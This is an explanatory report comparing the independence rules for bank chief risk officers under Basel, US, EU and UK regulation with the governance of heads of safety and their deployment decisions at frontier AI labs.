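# Chief risk officer independence in banking compared with heads of safety at frontier AI labs

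## What is a chief risk officer, and what is an AI lab's head of safety?

A chief risk officer is the senior manager who runs a bank's risk management function, the staff who estimate how much the bank could lose and try to keep that amount within limits the board has agreed. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ executives whose work is partly similar. They test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, and they advise on whether to release it. Their titles differ between labs and change often, so in this report "head of safety" means the executive who leads a lab's assessment of severe risks from its models.

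Both officers are in an awkward position because they have to give their employer advice that costs it money. Banking authorities have written rules for protecting chief risk officers, while AI labs mostly write their own rules for their heads of safety.

### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, agrees on the strategy and supervises the executives. The chief executive and a few other top managers run the business from day to day, and some of them may also sit on the board. An independent director is a board member with no management job and no tie that would impede objective judgement.

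Boards do much of their work in committees, such as an audit committee to oversee the accounts and a compensation committee to oversee pay. A board risk committee hears from the chief risk officer and advises the full board on how much risk to take.

Unlike most companies, banks lend out other people's deposits and answer to a supervisor, a public authority that examines them and can order them to change. Because banks lend out deposits, guidance from the Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, ranks shareholders' interests below depositors', particularly at retail banks (*Corporate governance*, 2026). A bank's board is supposed to set its "risk appetite" in advance, which is the amount and kinds of risk the bank will accept. The chief risk officer turns that into limits, such as a rule that no more than a tenth of all lending can go to property developers.

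Outside directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them, which weakens their oversight. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2023) argued that directors need independent support from inside the company to oversee executives. He assigned this role mainly to internal audit, but also included a reporting line from the chief risk officer to the board risk committee.

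### The three lines of defence

Banks split risk work among the people who take risks, an independent function that challenges them, and internal audit, which checks on both. This is usually called the three lines of defence. Schuett says the model was first mentioned explicitly in about 2003 and became widely adopted after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

Suppose a lending desk wants to lend $20 million to a property developer. The desk is the first line of defense. Its bankers know the borrower, estimate the chance of default, give the loan a risk rating and stay responsible for the loan after it is made. The second line is the risk management function, which brings in no business. Its staff check whether the rating is too favorable and whether the loan would push the bank over its limit for property, and they report their findings to senior management and the board.

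The third line reviews the loan file months later. According to *The Three Lines of Defense in Credit Risk* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, loan reviewers usually do this work. They check the accuracy of ratings, the quality of the underwriting and whether the same fault recurs across the portfolio. They assess whether the other two groups managed the loans, but do not manage the loans themselves.

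NCUA's *Three Lines of Defense*, from the regulator of US credit unions, has the business unit assess its own risk, the risk oversight function review that assessment, and internal audit review both. Not all practitioners draw the boundaries in the same place. The Basel Committee puts the compliance department in the second line, while Bank Director's *The Gap in the Three Lines of Credit Risk Management Defense* puts it in the third.

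A lab's closest equivalent to a large loan is a model release. Suppose a new model is unusually good at biology. Under Schuett's proposal, the researchers who trained it and the product team who will sell it are the first line, responsible for estimating the danger and adding safeguards. A risk team in the second line provides expertise they lack and challenges their results when it sees reason to, for example if it doubts that the testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous knowledge. An internal auditor in the third line checks whether the other two missed anything and reports the findings to the board.

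Schuett wrote in 2023 that medium-sized labs usually had no internal audit team. Most had no dedicated risk team either, though OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was a recent exception. That description is now somewhat out of date. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is third-line work, but it doesn't assess whether the decisions were sound.

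### What a chief risk officer does in a week

The Basel Committee's list of duties suggests what a chief risk officer's week might look like. The chief risk officer might start with a report showing that property lending is close to its limit, and ask the head of lending what he plans to do about it. Next might be a meeting about a new product, such as a mortgage for people with irregular incomes. The Committee wants banks to delay launching a product until they can manage its risks, so someone has to be willing to ask for a delay.

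The chief risk officer reads stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose if, for instance, house prices fell by a third. The officer also explains to directors who are not statisticians what the bank's risk models assume and where they could be wrong, trains staff, and has a say in strategy and the design of bonus schemes. When the board risk committee meets, it expects the officer to report which limits the bank has breached and how managers plan to correct the breaches.

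Much of this is routine. The conflict with people who earn revenue comes from disagreements about odds, and the $20 million loan shows why they are so hard to settle. If the borrower pays two percentage points more than the money costs the bank, the desk earns $400,000 a year. Say that a default would cost the bank half the loan. With a 1% chance of default each year, the expected annual loss is

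$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$100{,}000,$$

and the loan is a good one. At 5% the expected loss is $500,000 and the bank should turn it down. But even at 5%, nineteen years in twenty pass without a default. The desk books its $400,000, the bankers collect their bonuses, and the chief risk officer who objected looks like an obstacle.

One year's results cannot show whether the banker or the chief risk officer was right. The banker has a personal reason to believe the 1% figure, and the losses the chief risk officer prevents never appear in the accounts. This is a large part of the case for keeping risk managers out of revenue generation, as the Basel Committee asks. It means at least one person involved in the decision has no bonus that depends on the lower figure.

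### What a head of safety does

A lab's head of safety works under a safety framework, the lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. Staff first write threat models, which describe who might use a model to do harm and how. They then design tests to see how much the model would help those people do it.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, test results help place a model in one of three tiers for each of three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation of the public, and expects that monitoring after release may work better for it than testing beforehand. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives people with a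 basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would give them. A model can reach the third tier by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The tests are seldom conclusive. OpenAI treats the abilities its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

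The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are automatic filters, flag requests about subjects such as biology or cybersecurity, and the system then either refuses the request or passes it to a less capable model.

Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board-level Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final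 decision together.

Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the jump in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5 was a more ordinary release. In its *System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the model, Anthropic reported its pre-deployment tests and judged the model no more capable overall than one it already offered to the public.

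A head of safety's job can straddle the first and second lines in a way that has no neat parallel in a bank. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, a job listing from December 2025, made one person responsible for capability tests, threat models and safeguards. That person would oversee the design of a safeguard and also guide the interpretation of the tests that inform a launch. This is a little like asking the banker who structured a loan to grade it, though the comparison is not exact, since a bank's risk managers also propose ways to reduce risks. The listing may no longer describe the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

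### Six tests of independence

"Independent" is vague unless we specify who can do what to whom. We can draw six questions from the Basel Committee's guidance on chief risk officers and ask them of any company. The Committee seldom gives reasons for its rules, but the failure each one is meant to prevent is not hard to guess.

1. Does the officer have a direct line to the board or its risk committee? Without one, a chief executive can soften bad news, or sit on it, before the directors hear.
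2. Can the officer meet directors privately, with no executives in the room? An officer whose boss is listening may leave the most serious doubts unspoken.
3. Is the officer free of other executive duties? Dual hatting, where one person holds a control post and another executive post, can leave the officer judging risks that serve their own targets.
4. Does the board control the officer's appointment and removal? If the chief executive controls them, an officer who objects can give way to one who does not.
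5. Must the company disclose a removal? A company that may keep quiet can pass off the dismissal of a troublesome officer as an ordinary departure.
6. Does someone outside the business lines set the officer's pay and budget? Managers who hold the purse strings can reward leniency and starve the risk function of staff.

The tests depend on one another. Private meetings with directors do little for an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss, and a board with formal control over dismissal may simply approve whatever the chief executive proposes. Disclosing the officer's departure helps when the board is this compliant, because outsiders can then ask why the officer left.

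### Independence, authority and expertise

An officer who passes all six tests of independence can form and report a judgement without fear of punishment or hope of reward, but may still lack the authority to act on it, most plainly through a veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, however independent its members may be, because the company's leadership may reject its advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does have authority, since the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, but the officer's independence depends on other things, such as who can remove them.

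More authority can make a chief risk officer less independent. The Basel Committee notes that some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves loans. They learn a good deal there, but they are badly placed to criticise a loan later if they approved it. Some banks therefore let the chief risk officer veto loans but not approve them.

Expertise is also separate from independence. Schuett reports a 2015 critique of the three lines by Arndorfer and Minto, in which the weaknesses include second-line staff who sit too close to profit-seekers and second-line staff who lack the skill to challenge the first line. Making staff more independent doesn't give them that skill. A retired bank supervisor who answers only to the board may be fully independent and still have to rely on the desk's own account of how it prices a complicated loan. Schuett adds that risk staff may not recognise that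 they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

Independence and expertise are probably harder to combine at an AI lab than at a bank, because the people best able to judge what a new model can do are often those who built it.

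## What do the Basel principles ask of a bank?

The six tests all come from *Corporate governance* (CGO10), a chapter of the Basel Committee's guidelines. Principle 6 covers the risk management function. The rules on the chief risk officer take up only four paragraphs, 10.104 to 10.107, and a few footnotes deal with the awkward cases.

### Where the rules came from

The financial crisis of 2007–08 exposed banks whose boards had not understood how much risk the banks were taking, and whose risk managers lacked the standing to stop it. The Basel Committee issued new governance guidance in 2010. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, reviewed how banks and supervisors had handled risk governance since the crisis. The Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced the 2010 text and expanded the guidance on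 how boards should oversee risk management and on what business units, risk teams and internal auditors should each do.

CGO10 is mostly the 2015 text in a new format, with some older material on internal controls. In November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to consult on consolidating its guidance, which ran to 76 documents. The chapter is dated 1 January 2026, but the Basel Committee (2026) first published it online on 26 February, as a draft for comment. The consolidation cut the volume of guidance by about three quarters, and the Committee said it did not intend to add new expectations. The rule on who approves a dismissal is consistent with that, since the same sentence appears in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary of the 2015 principles by the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors.

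The Basel Committee's consultation paper, *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), describes the draft as a historical compilation and says that some chapters might not match every member's current views. According to a Bank of Japan notice from November 2026, the Committee has finalised the guidelines and is consulting on a technical amendment. Wording and paragraph numbers taken from the draft may therefore differ slightly from the final version.

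### Which banks need the post, and what it must stay out of

Under paragraph 10.104, large, complex and internationally active banks should have a chief risk officer. Other banks should have one where their risk profile and local rules call for it. A banking group needs a chief risk officer for the whole group as well as risk officers in its subsidiaries. The chief risk officer can have another title, such as "head of risk", but must still meet the independence requirements, which rule out also selling products such as mortgages.

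Under paragraph 10.102, risk managers should be "sufficiently independent" of the business units and should take no part in generating revenue. The Committee accepts that they often work closely with particular units, and it wants them to have access to every business line that could create a material risk. For example, a risk manager may sit beside the property lending desk and read all its files, but the interest the desk earns on its loans should not count towards her targets. The Committee leaves the bank and its supervisor to decide how much separation is sufficient.

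Separation makes the risk function harder to staff, because people who understand how property loans go wrong have usually made such loans themselves. Some banks encourage or require staff to rotate between business and risk jobs. The Basel Committee sees this as useful because it raises the standing of risk management and helps each side learn how the other works. In a footnote, it sets the condition that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run or in which they took part in business decisions or approvals. For example, a former head of property lending could move to the risk function and oversee credit cards, but not property loans.

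The footnote sets no time limit, so on a literal reading the bar is permanent. It is also hard to apply to a chief risk officer, who oversees every kind of risk. One who came from the trading floor would have to leave the oversight of trading to somebody else. The obvious candidate is a deputy, but a deputy reports to the chief risk officer. The Committee offers no solution for this case.

### The direct line and the second job

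The Basel Committee asks in paragraph 10.106 that the chief risk officer "report directly to the board or its risk committee" and have unrestricted access to both. The paragraph doesn't mention the chief executive, so a bank could keep a second reporting line to the chief executive for everyday matters and still argue that it follows the guidance. The rule for the head of internal audit is more precise because it makes the line to the board or its audit committee the "primary" one.

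The officer should interact regularly with the directors and be able to meet them without executive directors, the managers who also sit on the board. The guidance sets no minimum number of private meetings, so a bank whose officer has never asked for one complies just as well as a bank that holds one every quarter. The two arrangements are probably quite different in practice, because an officer who has to request a private meeting signals to colleagues that something is wrong, which a regularly scheduled meeting avoids.

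Almost every rule in these paragraphs uses the word "should". The exception is information, where the officer "must have access" to everything necessary.

Under the same paragraph's rule against dual hatting, the chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief auditor and other senior managers should "in principle" not also serve as chief risk officer. The chief financial officer, for example, helps set the profit forecast. If she were also the chief risk officer, she would have to judge whether her own forecast depended on taking too much risk.

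A small bank may not be able to afford a chief risk officer who has no other role. Where this dual hatting is unavoidable, the Basel Committee asks in a footnote that the two roles be compatible and that combining them not weaken the bank's checks and balances. Its example is a chief risk officer who also leads on one particular area of risk. In a savings bank with forty staff, that might mean running information security too. Running the lending department would not meet these conditions, however short of staff the bank was. The footnote mentions smaller banks only as an example, so a larger bank could try to use the exception, but it would struggle to explain why it couldn't hire a second executive.

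### Who sits on the risk committee

A direct line to the board risk committee is less useful if the officer's colleagues in management dominate the committee, so paragraph 10.64 covers its membership. Systemically important banks, those whose failure would damage the wider financial system, should have a risk committee, and the Basel Committee strongly recommends one for other banks. The risk committee should be separate from the audit committee, and its chair should be an independent director who chairs neither the board nor any other committee. Most members should be independent, and some should have experience of risk management.

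The rules for the risk committee are looser than those for the audit committee, where every member should be independent or at least hold no management job. A bank's chief executive could sit on the risk committee. Where national law allows executives on the board, the board should keep each committee objective, for example by appointing only non-executives (paragraph 10.72).

A committee of five could satisfy the rule that most members be independent with three independent directors, the chief executive, and a director chosen by a large shareholder. But if the chief risk officer wanted to tell the committee that the chief executive had ignored a breached limit, the chief executive would have to leave the room first. And if the committee voted on dismissing the officer, the chief executive and the shareholder's director would need to persuade only one of the independent directors.

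### Appointment and removal

The strongest protection in the chapter is paragraph 10.107, under which the board or its risk committee should approve "appointment, dismissal and other changes" to the chief risk officer's position. The Basel Committee doesn't define "other changes", but the phrase seems meant to cover ways of sidelining an officer without dismissing them. For instance, a chief executive might move half of the officer's duties to another executive or insert a new manager between the officer and the board.

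The board or its audit committee is responsible for selecting the head of internal audit and, if necessary, dismissing them. The board only has to approve the choice of chief risk officer, which gives it less control. The chief executive may run the search and bring the directors a single name. The directors can refuse it, but they may never learn about a tougher candidate whom the chief executive passed over.

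The rule also doesn't bar the chief executive from voting on the officer's dismissal. The best argument for a bar comes from paragraph 10.76, which says a bank's conflict-of-interest policy should require directors to abstain when something may compromise their objectivity. This would seem to cover a chief executive whom the officer has just criticised to the board. But the paragraph doesn't mention this situation, and the chief executive can reply that judging subordinates is part of the job.

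If a bank removes its chief risk officer, it should also announce the removal publicly and discuss its reasons with the supervisor. It need not make those reasons public. The same duties apply when a bank removes its head of internal audit.

The Basel Committee doesn't explain this split, but there are sensible reasons for it. An officer who performed badly has some claim to privacy. And if a bank announced that it had dismissed its chief risk officer in a dispute over bad property loans, frightened depositors might withdraw their money, which could do more harm than the loans. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether the bank dismissed the officer for incompetence or for objecting too much.

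The supervisor is in a better position. Under paragraph 10.167, supervisors should talk regularly with the people responsible for risk management, so they may already have heard the officer's account. Paragraph 10.169 recommends that supervisors have the power to compel changes in a bank's policies, its senior management and even its board. In the private conversation, the bank therefore has to justify itself to a supervisor who can act on its answer.

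The rule still has several gaps:

- The bank doesn't need the supervisor's consent, and it can hold the discussion after the officer has left.
- The Committee doesn't define removal. A bank that gives an officer the choice between resigning and being fired may describe the result as a resignation, and say nothing about the reasons.
- Paragraph 10.107 has no deadline for the public announcement. A general provision in paragraph 10.158 asks banks to disclose material developments "without undue delay", but only as the law requires.

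The gap over resignations looks like the most serious of these, because senior executives often leave by agreement. A supervisor could close much of it by treating every early departure as a removal until the bank shows otherwise.

### Pay and budget

The board or its risk committee should also review and approve the officer's performance, pay and budget. Under paragraph 10.147, the board, together with its compensation committee if it has one, should approve the pay of the bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and head of internal audit.

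Paragraph 10.148 says a bank should set the pay of all risk, compliance and internal audit staff independently of any business line they oversee, and should judge their performance "principally" on their own objectives. A risk manager's objectives might include finishing a stress test on time or finding faulty ratings before the auditors do.

The word "principally" leaves some room for a chief risk officer's bonus to depend on other measures. A bonus based 70% on risk objectives and 30% on the whole bank's profit would probably fit the wording. One $20 million loan would hardly change that bonus, since its $400,000 profit is a tiny part of a large bank's total. Leaving a whole market, such as property lending in a boom, would reduce the bonus significantly, and a board most needs an unbiased opinion on decisions of this size.

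The Basel Committee asks for "sufficient staffing", with people who know the products and markets as well as risk management techniques, but it sets no minimum budget for risk management. A board can meet the rule by approving a budget without asking how many loans each reviewer has to check, but it then learns little about whether the staffing is sufficient.

A large guaranteed payment on dismissal could make an officer braver, but the Committee considers these "golden parachutes" generally unsound when executives receive them regardless of performance. It therefore relies on procedure to protect the officer, and its guidance offers no financial protection to someone who expects to lose a year's income by speaking up.

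### Challenge, veto and approval

None of these paragraphs gives the chief risk officer a general power to stop a deal. Under paragraph 10.101, the risk function's tasks include "influencing and, when necessary, challenging decisions" that create material risk. In some cases the function may direct a business to reduce or hedge a risk. When the bank decides to exceed its limits anyway, the risk function reports the exception to the board and monitors the position.

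According to a footnote in the Basel principles, some banks let the chief risk officer veto a loan but not vote for it. Suppose instead that the officer joins the credit committee in approving a $20 million loan to a developer for a block of flats. The following year the developer misses a payment, and the officer finds that the bankers never checked how many of the flats had buyers. To report this to the board, the officer has to admit a share in the mistake. If the officer had held only a veto, the bankers would have had to make the case for the loan themselves, and the officer would have had no approval to defend.

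The separation isn't perfect, because an officer who had a veto and did not use it will seem to have agreed to the loan, and the bankers will surely say so if it fails. The Basel Committee reports that some banks have found the veto to be better practice, but does not recommend it to all banks.

### How much force the principles have

The Basel Committee has no formal authority over any country and its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members' commitments. Members have agreed to implement its standards, such as its rules on capital, in full for internationally active banks. But CGO10 is a guideline, and the Committee only "encourages full adoption" of guidelines.

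Paragraph 10.7 lets each country apply the provisions as its authorities see fit. Some countries may have to change their laws to adopt a principle, and others may have to modify the principle slightly. Under paragraph 10.9, banks should apply the principles in proportion to their size, complexity and risk. A village savings bank and a global investment bank can therefore both follow paragraph 10.107 in different ways.

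Outside checks are limited too. The Committee's programme for assessing whether members have adopted its standards doesn't cover the guidelines. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries' banking supervision against a separate document, the Core Principles, which the Basel Committee (2024) describes as minimum standards. Since the Core Principles also deal with governance and risk management, assessors may well look at how a country's banks treat their risk officers, but they don't grade the country on CGO10.

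The Basel Committee relies mainly on national supervisors to put its principles into effect. Supervisors should issue their own guidance or rules on governance, examine how each bank's board deals with its risk function, and set a timetable when they order a bank to fix a problem. A bank that dismisses its chief risk officer without disclosing it has departed from the Basel guidance wherever it operates, but whether it has broken an enforceable rule depends on the country.

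## Which of these rules are binding law, and where?

Large banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom must have a head of risk who can report directly to the board. The law differs most on dismissal. EU and UK rules forbid a bank to remove this officer without the board's approval. The main US regulation has no such rule. A separate set of US standards does, but it may soon apply to only a handful of banks. The Basel Committee recommends that banks announce the removal publicly, but none of these banking rules requires it, though securities law may require a listed bank to report some departures.

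### The Federal Reserve's regulation

A large American bank usually belongs to a holding company, a parent that may also own a stockbroker or an asset manager. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the parent. The Federal Reserve's rules on risk management are in Regulation YY, which has the force of federal law and uses "must" where the Basel principles mostly use "should".

The authority for these rules comes from section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which originally covered holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply tougher standards from $100 billion. A separate clause, which applies from $50 billion, requires a risk committee with at least one risk expert but not a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve added the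 chief risk officer requirement itself, so it could weaken or drop it without a vote in Congress.

Section 252.33 of the regulation requires holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets to have a board risk committee whose "sole and exclusive function" is risk management. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep records of its decisions and report directly to the full board. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

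The committee's chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and is not a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The regulation calls the whole committee independent, but it applies these tests only to the chair. The Basel Committee goes further and asks for a majority of independent members.

The company must also appoint a chief risk officer who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The officer oversees the company's risk limits, reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee, and sends it a report at least every quarter. If the chief executive wants to keep a failing control out of the quarterly report, the officer can reply that omitting it would break a federal regulation.

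The company must make sure the officer's pay is "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the risks the company takes. The regulation gives no formula, so, like the Basel wording, it may allow a bonus that depends partly on the whole company's profit. It also doesn't specify who should set the officer's pay.

The regulation requires the chief risk officer to "report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer", while the Basel principles call only for a reporting line to the board. Reporting to the chief executive as well has practical advantages, since the chief executive hears about problems early enough to fix them and no other executive can come between the two. But the officer then has two bosses and works with one of them, the chief executive, every day. The regulation doesn't make either line primary, so a chief executive could write the officer's appraisal,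 and even decide whether the officer keeps the job, without breaking it.

Section 252.33 of Regulation YY does not require the board or its risk committee to approve a chief risk officer's dismissal, or the company to announce the dismissal or discuss its reasons with the Federal Reserve. Those duties come from the Basel principles, which are not law. Section 252.33 also has no rule on private meetings with directors or on second jobs.

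A bank supervisor might still build a case against a chief executive who dismissed an officer for an unwelcome report. Section 252.33 requires the company to have processes for "ensuring the independence of the risk-management function", and such a dismissal would suggest that they had failed. But this argument depends on the chief executive's motive, which is hard to prove. A rule requiring a board vote would be much easier to enforce, because the examiner could check the minutes for the vote.

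The Federal Reserve applies the same chief risk officer requirements to holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, under section 252.22. A company that grows past $50 billion has about two years to comply. Neither section sets a deadline for replacing an officer who leaves, so examiners have to judge whether a vacancy has lasted too long.

These requirements appear not to have changed in 2026. In July, eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* (2026), the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulation, still listed $50 billion and $100 billion as the thresholds for the two groups of rules. The Federal Reserve (2026) amended Regulation YY effective 2 November, but it describes the amendments as changes to stress testing.

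The thresholds may soon change. The Federal Reserve plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. It is also considering adjusting its fixed dollar thresholds every five years, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported in December. If the $50 billion threshold rose, Regulation YY would no longer require some mid-sized companies to employ a chief risk officer.

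### The OCC's heightened standards

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, the Federal Reserve supervises the holding company and the OCC supervises the main bank. In 2014 the OCC adopted "heightened standards" (Appendix D to part 30 of its regulations) for banks with $50 billion or more in assets.

The OCC's heightened standards are guidelines, and most of them use the word "should", but section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the OCC enforce them. If a bank falls short, the OCC may demand a plan to fix the problem. If the bank doesn't produce an acceptable plan, or doesn't carry it out, the OCC issues an order, and a bank that defies the order can face a court case and fines. The standards are therefore weaker than a regulation but much stronger than the Basel principles.

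The OCC calls the officer a "Chief Risk Executive", who ranks one level below the chief executive and leads an independent risk management unit. A bank may have more than one. Under paragraph I.E.7 of the standards:

- the board or its risk committee approves "all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of these executives;
- the board or its risk committee also approves their annual pay;
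- the executives have unrestricted access to the board and its committees;
- no executive from a front line unit oversees an independent risk management unit.

The first of these is the protection missing from Regulation YY. The OCC put it in the definition of "independent risk management", which doesn't by itself oblige a bank to do anything. The obligation comes from a later paragraph that lists the duties of independent risk management. If a chief executive acting alone can dismiss the head of risk, the bank has no independent risk management as the OCC defines it, so it can't comply with that paragraph.

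The ban on front line executives is broad because front line units include those that bring in revenue, try to cut expenses, or provide operational support or technology. A chief operating officer who runs the bank's computer systems therefore normally could not oversee its risk managers. The chief executive can oversee them because the head of risk is directly below the chief executive.

Appendix D also covers disagreements with the chief executive, more directly than Basel or the Federal Reserve does. When risk managers and a business unit differ significantly over a risk, the risk managers should tell both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. When they differ with the chief executive, they should tell the board or its risk committee. For example, the chief executive might want to keep expanding property lending while the head of risk expects prices to fall sharply.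 Appendix D makes it part of the head of risk's job to tell the directors, which might look disloyal if it were a personal choice.

Like Regulation YY, the standards have no rule on announcing a removal or explaining it to the supervisor. As under Basel, the board may simply approve a candidate the chief executive picked.

### The proposal to exempt most banks

In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), this would reduce the number of individual banks under the standards from 38 to eight, or from 31 to five if banks with the same parent are counted as one. A law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* (2026), uses the second count.

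The OCC mainly argues that the standards are too burdensome for all but the largest banks, and refers to their "extreme prescriptiveness" in the Federal Register notice. It expects the boards of banks outside the standards to have more time for strategy and the most important risks, and its own examiners to spend less time on paperwork. It first considered a threshold of $500 billion, then settled on $700 billion to match a recent rule on bank capital.

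Some of this is persuasive. The standards cover the contents of internal audit reports, the board's annual self-assessment and a written programme for developing talent, and a regional bank could probably manage its risks well without following all of that exactly. But the clause on removing the head of risk requires only perhaps one board vote every few years, and the proposal would drop it along with everything else.

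The OCC also argues that other laws, including section 252.33 of Regulation YY, already encourage good governance. That argument is reasonable for risk committees and quarterly reports, which section 252.33 requires, but not for dismissals. If the OCC adopts the proposal as written, a national bank with $400 billion in assets could usually let its chief executive alone decide to dismiss the chief risk officer without breaching either the adopted text or section 252.33.

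A bank below the threshold would still be subject to the standards if its parent also controlled a bank above it. The OCC could also apply them to any bank whose operations it found highly complex or unusually risky, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It has asked the public whether some standards should continue to apply to the banks it would release. Keeping the clause on removal for those banks would be sensible.

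The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. Comments closed on 2 March, and the OCC's list of bulletins for the year had no final version by 2 December. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the list skips two numbers.

The OCC also asked in the same proposal whether it should rescind the standards entirely, and perhaps reissue them as guidance without legal force. In March the OCC (2026) rescinded companion guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis.

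### The European Union

Under Article 76(5) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from "the management body in its supervisory function", meaning the board in its role of overseeing the managers. The directive binds member states, which must write it into national law, and each bank follows its own country's version.

In Germany, the board that votes on dismissing a chief risk officer is a separate supervisory board, and the bank's executives can't sit on it. The chief executive therefore has no vote on dismissing an officer who has just criticised him. The Basel principles do not rule out such a vote. The rule is harder to apply in countries where executives and outside directors sit on one board, because the bank has to work out how the board can act as overseer while the chief executive is a member of it.

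The directive also requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk, who can report to the board in its supervisory role independently of senior management. A smaller bank may give the job to someone with other duties if there is no conflict of interest. At significant banks, only non-executive directors may sit on the risk committee. The remuneration committee, where the bank has one, directly oversees the pay of senior risk officers. Pay for control staff must not depend on the results of the businesses they monitor.

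A 2024 amendment extended the protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit. Member states had until January 2026 to put it into national law. Without this change, a bank that wanted to silence criticism could leave the head of risk in place and remove the head of compliance, who may have found the same problem.

The European Banking Authority, which promotes consistent supervision across the EU, adds detail through guidelines. Under the 2021 version, a significant bank should promptly tell its supervisor when the board approves removing the head of risk, and give the main reasons. Banks have to make every effort to follow these guidelines, and a national authority that doesn't intend to comply must explain why. In 2025 the Authority consulted on a revised version to reflect the amended directive.

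So a European supervisor should learn why the officer left. But the bank does not need the supervisor's consent, and neither the directive nor the guidelines require the bank to tell the public.

### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the EU's protection against removal in its own rules, so the board must still approve the dismissal of a head of risk. Unlike the US and the EU directive, the UK also requires regulators to approve each chief risk officer before the officer starts work.

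UK regulators define the chief risk officer's post as a "senior management function" (SMF4). A bank applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, to approve its candidate. The authority needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator. The application includes a statement of the officer's responsibilities. The regulators assess the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and can refuse approval.

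This approval makes it harder for the chief executive to replace an officer who objects too much with a more compliant one. Two regulators must approve the replacement, and they will want to know what happened to the previous officer. The bank must tell the regulators when an approved officer leaves, and report anything that bears on the officer's fitness. The public register of approved people then shows that the officer no longer holds the post, but not why. Of the regimes here, this is the closest to the public announcement Basel calls for, but it is still not very close, because a reader has to think to check the register.

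UK rules also require a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for protecting the independence of the risk function, including the chief risk officer. The bank usually chooses the outside director who chairs the risk committee. If the chief executive halves the risk team's staff or forces out the chief risk officer, regulators can ask that director what she did about it. Under US rules, they would have to ask the whole board, and each director could more easily rely on the others.

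The chief risk officer is also personally responsible. The regulators can fine officers, or ban them from the industry, for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area, so an officer who stays silent about a dangerous portfolio takes a personal risk. This threat may deter good candidates, or encourage officers to spend more time documenting warnings than making sure anyone acts on them. In 2025 the government and the regulators consulted on simplifying the approval regime, so some of the procedures may change.

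### What happens when a bank breaks the rules

American supervisors usually raise problems with a bank privately first. An examiner who finds a fault can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. If the bank doesn't, or if the fault is serious, the supervisor can order it to change its practices, fine it, and in some cases remove individual executives or directors.

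In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and internal controls. The accompanying order cited the heightened standards in Appendix D and the bank's failure to establish effective independent risk management. The case covered much more than one officer's reporting line, though, and a supervisor would be unlikely to impose so large a fine for a missing board vote.

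It has since become harder for examiners to act on such faults. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule that directs examiners towards material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that the agencies want less attention on process and documentation. A chief risk officer's independence is largely a matter of process until the bank loses money. An examiner who objects that the head of lending oversees the risk team may now have to show what material harm this could cause, which would be difficult during a property boom.

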